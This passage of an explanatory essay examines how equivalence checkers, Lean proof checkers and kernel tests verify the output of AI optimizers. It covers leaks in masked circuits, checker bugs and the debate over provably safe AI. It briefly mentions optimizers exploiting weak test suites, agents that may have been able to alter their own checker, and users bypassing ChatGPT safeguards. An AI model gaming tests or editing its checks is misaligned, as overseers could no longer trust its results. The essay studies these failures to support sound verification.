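The two results are shares of the correct answer, because c₁ XOR c₂ = (a₁ XOR a₂)(b₁ XOR b₂) = ab. No single wire reveals a or b once the signals have settled. But an optimizer can save an AND gate by factoring out b₂:

```
c2 = (r XOR a2b1) XOR (a1 XOR a2)b2
```

Both versions give the same c₂ for all 32 combinations of the five input bits, so an equivalence checker would accept the change. But the new circuit contains a wire that carries a₁ XOR a₂, which is the secret bit a, so the power used by that wire depends directly on the secret.

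Srivastava, Miftah and colleagues (2025), in *PoSyn*, warn that synthesis tools can weaken or remove masking because the protective logic looks redundant. *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (2020) notes that synthesis does not account for the security requirement in private circuits, the masking scheme this AND gate comes from.

Delay matters here too, because signals that arrive at different times cause glitches, brief wrong values that disappear before the next clock tick. *MaskedHLS* (2024) points out that glitches can recombine the shares and remove the protection. In the original masked AND gate, if r arrives last and is still 0, the output c₂ briefly equals ab XOR a₁b₁. This is 1 in a quarter of cases if ab is 0, and in three quarters of cases if ab is 1. An attacker with enough measurements could detect the difference, even though the optimizer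 hasn't changed any gates.

Bhandari, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ASCENT*, measured how much the choice between equivalent circuits can matter, though for unmasked circuits. They used ABC's passes to produce many netlists for AES encryption and simulated attacks on the power that the gates use while they aren't switching. They also tested two countermeasures, QuadSeal and exhaustive logic balancing, which add copies of parts of the circuit to make its power use more even. The table shows how many power measurements the attacker needed to find the key:

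| AES circuit | Standard ABC recipe | Recipe chosen for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 2,800 | 9,100 |
| QuadSeal | 12,500 | 42,500 |
| Exhaustive logic balancing | 28,000 | 87,000 |

The passes preserve the circuit's function, so an equivalence check can't distinguish the two columns. With QuadSeal, the more resistant circuit was 10 per cent larger and 13 per cent slower. An optimizer that scores only area and delay would therefore reject it.

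Shi and colleagues' language model flattened nested logic in a security module, and the system judged each edit by equivalence, area and delay. If the module had contained masking, none of these tests would have detected the loss of masking. Designers who optimize circuits with masking have to exclude the masked parts from optimization or test the final gates for leakage.

### Hidden behaviour in a combinational block

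An equivalence proof rules out every hidden change to the outputs of a combinational circuit. If an optimizer produced a 64-bit multiplier that gave a wrong product for one secret pair of numbers, random tests would almost certainly miss it among the 2^128 possible pairs. But that pair would be a counterexample, so no valid proof of equivalence could exist. The multiplier also can't start failing after a million correct answers, because a combinational circuit has no memory in which to count them.

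The proof doesn't restrict the circuit's output for inputs where the specification doesn't define one. If such an input occurs, the circuit may output any value.

The proof also doesn't restrict what happens inside the circuit. A netlist could contain an extra gate that recombines two shares of a key and drives a row of inverters that lead nowhere. All the outputs would be correct, but the inverters' power use would reveal the key. An optimizer that rewards small area would normally delete these gates, but in the masked AND gate, the smaller circuit is the one that exposes the secret.

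## Why the arrangement works for circuits and how far it carries over

An unreliable optimizer is useful for circuits because a reference to check its output against already exists, the model of the gates is exact, and a failed check does little harm. It also helps that the checker is separate from the optimizer and that a wrong estimate of area or delay doesn't make the circuit compute wrong results. Each of these conditions can be missing, sometimes even within chip design.

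### What circuits have in their favour

Anyone who optimizes a circuit already has one that works and can use it as the reference for the new one. For an adder or a multiplier, the reference can also be a formula.

New designs have no such reference, and verifying them is one of the most expensive parts of chip development. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* cites estimates that verification takes 60 to 70 per cent of cost and schedule. It also cites a 2024 industry study in which the average project had more than 14 verification engineers at its peak, compared with about 12 design engineers. These engineers must gather requirements from text, tables, diagrams and timing descriptions, then write them as formal properties. A design can satisfy every property and still not do what its designers wanted. It is therefore much easier to check that a replacement block of logic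 has the same function as the original than to formally verify a new design.

Even an existing reference may leave something out, such as the power use through which the rewritten masked AND gate leaks its secret.

Equivalence proofs also treat every wire as a 0 or a 1. This works for synchronous chips, but a proof about the logic of Thompson's evolved circuit would have revealed little about its behaviour.

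Proving a circuit correct depends more on having an exact definition of correct behavior than on having a finite number of inputs. Exhaustive simulation can check every input of a small circuit, but a 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 input pairs, so proofs use algebra and logic to cover them all. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers in a similar way.

When a check fails or times out, the optimizer keeps the old circuit. If each proposal takes c units of compute to make and check, and a fraction p of them pass, an accepted circuit takes c/p units on average. With one success in ten attempts, that is 10c, which is often practical.

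This option may not exist for a system that is already running. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that it would be unsafe to switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use, and calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup needs its own safety argument, which has to cover any situation the main controller might leave the car in.

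Most of the circuit optimizers can't change their checker, although the agents that rewrote ABC may have been able to. The optimizers also measure quality separately from correctness. This separation fails when a design may trade accuracy for speed, as with the multiply-accumulate unit that ARES optimized. For a medical diagnosis, the two can't be separated at all, because a good diagnosis is mainly a correct one.

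### The Riemann hypothesis

Machine-checked mathematics meets most of these conditions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, the theorem prover that Kaufmann and Saccomani used for multipliers. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too many for ordinary peer review. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

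The statement of the hypothesis plays the part of the reference circuit. The zeta function ζ assigns a complex number to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis describes all its other zeros. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, it takes this form:

If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

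Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted Mathlib's version.

To check the proof, volunteers first exported it to a plain data file, so that malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not interfere. Two programs compared the theorem in this file with a separate copy of the statement that depended only on Mathlib. This confirmed that Alpöge had not proved a slightly different theorem. Several independently written checkers then verified the steps of the proof.

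*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks. The exported proof is 62 gigabytes. The checker con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80. A third, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not handle one definition. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", not as a rejection, much as a careful equivalence checker reports "unknown".

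A circuit optimizer can estimate area and delay, but no program measures how much a proof explains. Torres notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof.

### When the statement is the hard part

Few theorems have such a short and carefully vetted statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning:

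For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. People would notice this error quickly because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement contained an extra condition that no numbers satisfy, Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem.

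In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader could easily assume it did.

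Some statements also depend on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Checking such a statement is more like reviewing the specification of a new chip than comparing two multipliers.

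### A false proof that passed two checkers

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's core, which checks proofs, and nanoda both accepted it.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains the failure. Lean's core didn't check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the version in question had a different bug and accepted the faulty expression there. A corrected version already existed.

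*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) uses the case to argue against storing full proofs for a second check. Paulson knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught an error that a theorem prover's core had missed, and he saw the second checker as an added burden that can also fail. de Moura replied that independent checking still helps, because the false proof needed two different bugs to pass, but that users have to keep both programs up to date.

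As with equivalence checkers, a second checker doesn't protect against a bug it shares with the first. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's core because its developer had copied the core's method for handling these definitions, so agreement between the two on this proof would have added no evidence.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official core checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Another checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust. A bug in Lean's compiler could affect con-leche despite its proof, but the same bug is very unlikely to exist in the Rust compiler.

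### GPU and TPU kernels

In AI computing, a kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU) or a TPU. Like a circuit, a kernel usually has a simple reference version and a vast number of possible faster ones. Language models now write many of these, but developers usually check them with tests.

One reason is rounding. Processors store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result:

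```
(10^20 − 10^20) + 1   = 1
10^20 + (−10^20 + 1)  = 0
```

In the second line, the processor rounds −10^20 + 1 back to −10^20. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports that most optimizations change the order of the arithmetic, so optimized kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit. Tests therefore allow small differences, which can hide real mistakes, such as a missing step that limits extreme values. A GPU kernel also runs thousands of threads at once. If two of them use the same memory without proper coordination, the result can depend on which accesses it first, and the error may appear extremely rarely.

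Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on three software tasks at Google, with different grounds for trusting the results:

| Task | Gain | Ground for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | The new rule only ranks machines that can run the job |
| Dividing matrix multiplications into blocks | Kernels 23% faster on average | The division doesn't change the mathematical operation |
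| Attention, a central calculation in language models | Kernel 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then expert review |

The first two are correct by construction, like a prefix adder. For the attention kernel, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code in a form that people rarely edit by hand. During the search, each version had to match the original on random inputs. Novikov and colleagues report that human experts then confirmed the final version for all possible inputs, but they don't describe how. Experts can't do this for every candidate in a long search.

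*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies the agent to a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. A central operation became 2.5 times as fast in one of the two schemes tested, and two operations in the other became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

For the first scheme, the tests encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected values. An early version didn't cover all the values of a lookup table with three input bits, so the team had to add the missing ones. Such gaps matter because optimizers in many fields have exploited weak test suites. The table has only eight rows, so testing all of them took little computation.

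The largest gain came from removing a number conversion, which cut the time from about 6.3 to 3.5 milliseconds. The change is safe because the values are whole numbers between 0 and 255, which the bfloat16 number format represents exactly. It can't represent 257, which would become 256, so the edit is correct only as long as the rest of the program keeps the values in this range.

A person reviews the best program before it goes into the software library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to reduce this work with an automatic equivalence check, which they call an unsolved research problem. An equivalence check alone would not be enough if the optimizer could also change the encryption's parameters, because weaker encryption may run faster. In that case, they separately check that the parameters meet a standard level of security.

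Kernels have one advantage over circuits because candidates can be timed on real hardware. Both groups at Google did this on TPUs, while circuit optimizers have to rely on estimates.

### Proving that two kernels compute the same formula

Driscoll and colleagues developed Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It runs both kernels with symbols in place of numbers, taking each thread in turn until that thread reaches a barrier, where threads wait for each other. If the threads' memory accesses conflict before the barrier, Volta reports an error. Otherwise, every order of the threads provably leads to the same formula, so Volta needs to try only one. It then compares the two kernels' formulas.

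One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. For two scores x and y, with M the larger of the two, the reference and the faster version compute

```
reference:  e^x / (e^x + e^y)
faster:     e^(x−M) / (e^(x−M) + e^(y−M))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^M gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent. But the proof treats the values as exact real numbers. For x = y = 1000, e^1000 is too large for the usual floating-point formats, so the reference kernel fails, while the optimized kernel correctly returns 1/2. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the formula, but Volta would also accept an optimized kernel with worse rounding errors, so numerical accuracy has to be checked separately.

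Volta also requires the number of threads, the array sizes and the memory addresses to be known in advance, and it rejects kernels that don't meet these conditions. Driscoll and colleagues argue that most fast kernels do meet them. Volta compared the formulas for each of their benchmarks in less than three minutes. It works on code for NVIDIA's GPUs, so it doesn't solve Google's problem with TPU kernels.

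Other researchers are working on similar checks. *RESOLVE* (2026) combines testing, reduction and proof, *Racer* (2026) uses symbolic equivalence checking to search for kernel bugs, and *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an enumerative equivalence check for tensor programs.

### The case for checking AI outputs in general

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this division of labour to AI systems that act in the world. An AI would propose an action or a design, and a verifier would approve it only if there was either a proof that it was safe or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm. The verifier would need a formal safety specification and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect the world.

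An equivalence checker doesn't need a world model, because the specification describes the circuit's outputs directly. If an AI recommends a drug, its output is text, but the specification has to describe what happens to the patient.

They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

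In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building systems from components that come with proofs, from sensors and memory up to complete machines. The proofs would cover the physical hardware too, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their chips.

Critics object that the world outside a chip has no complete specification or exact model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's cells.

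Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these problems are serious. They call "harm" a vague term with controversial borderline cases. An easily measured substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations and stop doing so once an AI optimizes for it. But they argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal description of what the AI should do.

As for the world model, they answer that it can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

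(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001, this is 99 per cent over 10 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. They suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps if people correct the model in between. Otherwise the risk keeps adding up. In either case, someone has to estimate ε from real-world evidence.

They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't mean that people could write down its model in a checkable form. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate.

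Their alternative is to define a set of possible behaviours and prove safety for all of them. If this set is too broad, few useful actions can be proved safe. For example, a car could hardly drive past a pedestrian if it had to be safe whatever the pedestrian did.

A more convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

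Rice's theorem, which some critics also cite, doesn't rule out useful checks. It implies only that no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves safely. The equivalence of GPU programs is also undecidable in general, but Volta can handle many practical kernels because it rejects those that don't fit its rules. Designers can likewise restrict themselves to systems that are easier to verify, though this may exclude some of the most capable ones.

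Formal tools find rare errors that simulation would probably miss. But the 2026 *Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* describes simulation as still dominant, partly because large designs have too many states for formal tools to handle well. If complete proofs are often infeasible for a whole chip, they will be much harder to obtain for a household robot.

### Narrower uses

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours a mix of methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mix, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much proofs can cover.

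Some of their narrower proposals are much closer to circuit checking. A DNA synthesizer that refuses a fixed list of sequences only needs to compare strings exactly. Refusing everything that could help someone make a pathogen would require a model of how molecules cause disease. A proof that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials also avoids most of the difficulty, as long as it doesn't have to cover stolen passwords.

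In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes turning an algorithm learned by a neural network into ordinary code and then proving the code correct. He illustrates this with what he calls a toy example, a program that adds numbers. He also proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds. The addition example supports the method but not its use for such general systems, because addition has a complete specification, the same one as the adders above.

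Software with an exact specification is a more promising extension. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include translating a program from C into Rust and proving the two versions equivalent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the new code correct. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A pair of programs that only copied the data would also satisfy this theorem, so users have to measure separately how well the new code compresses.
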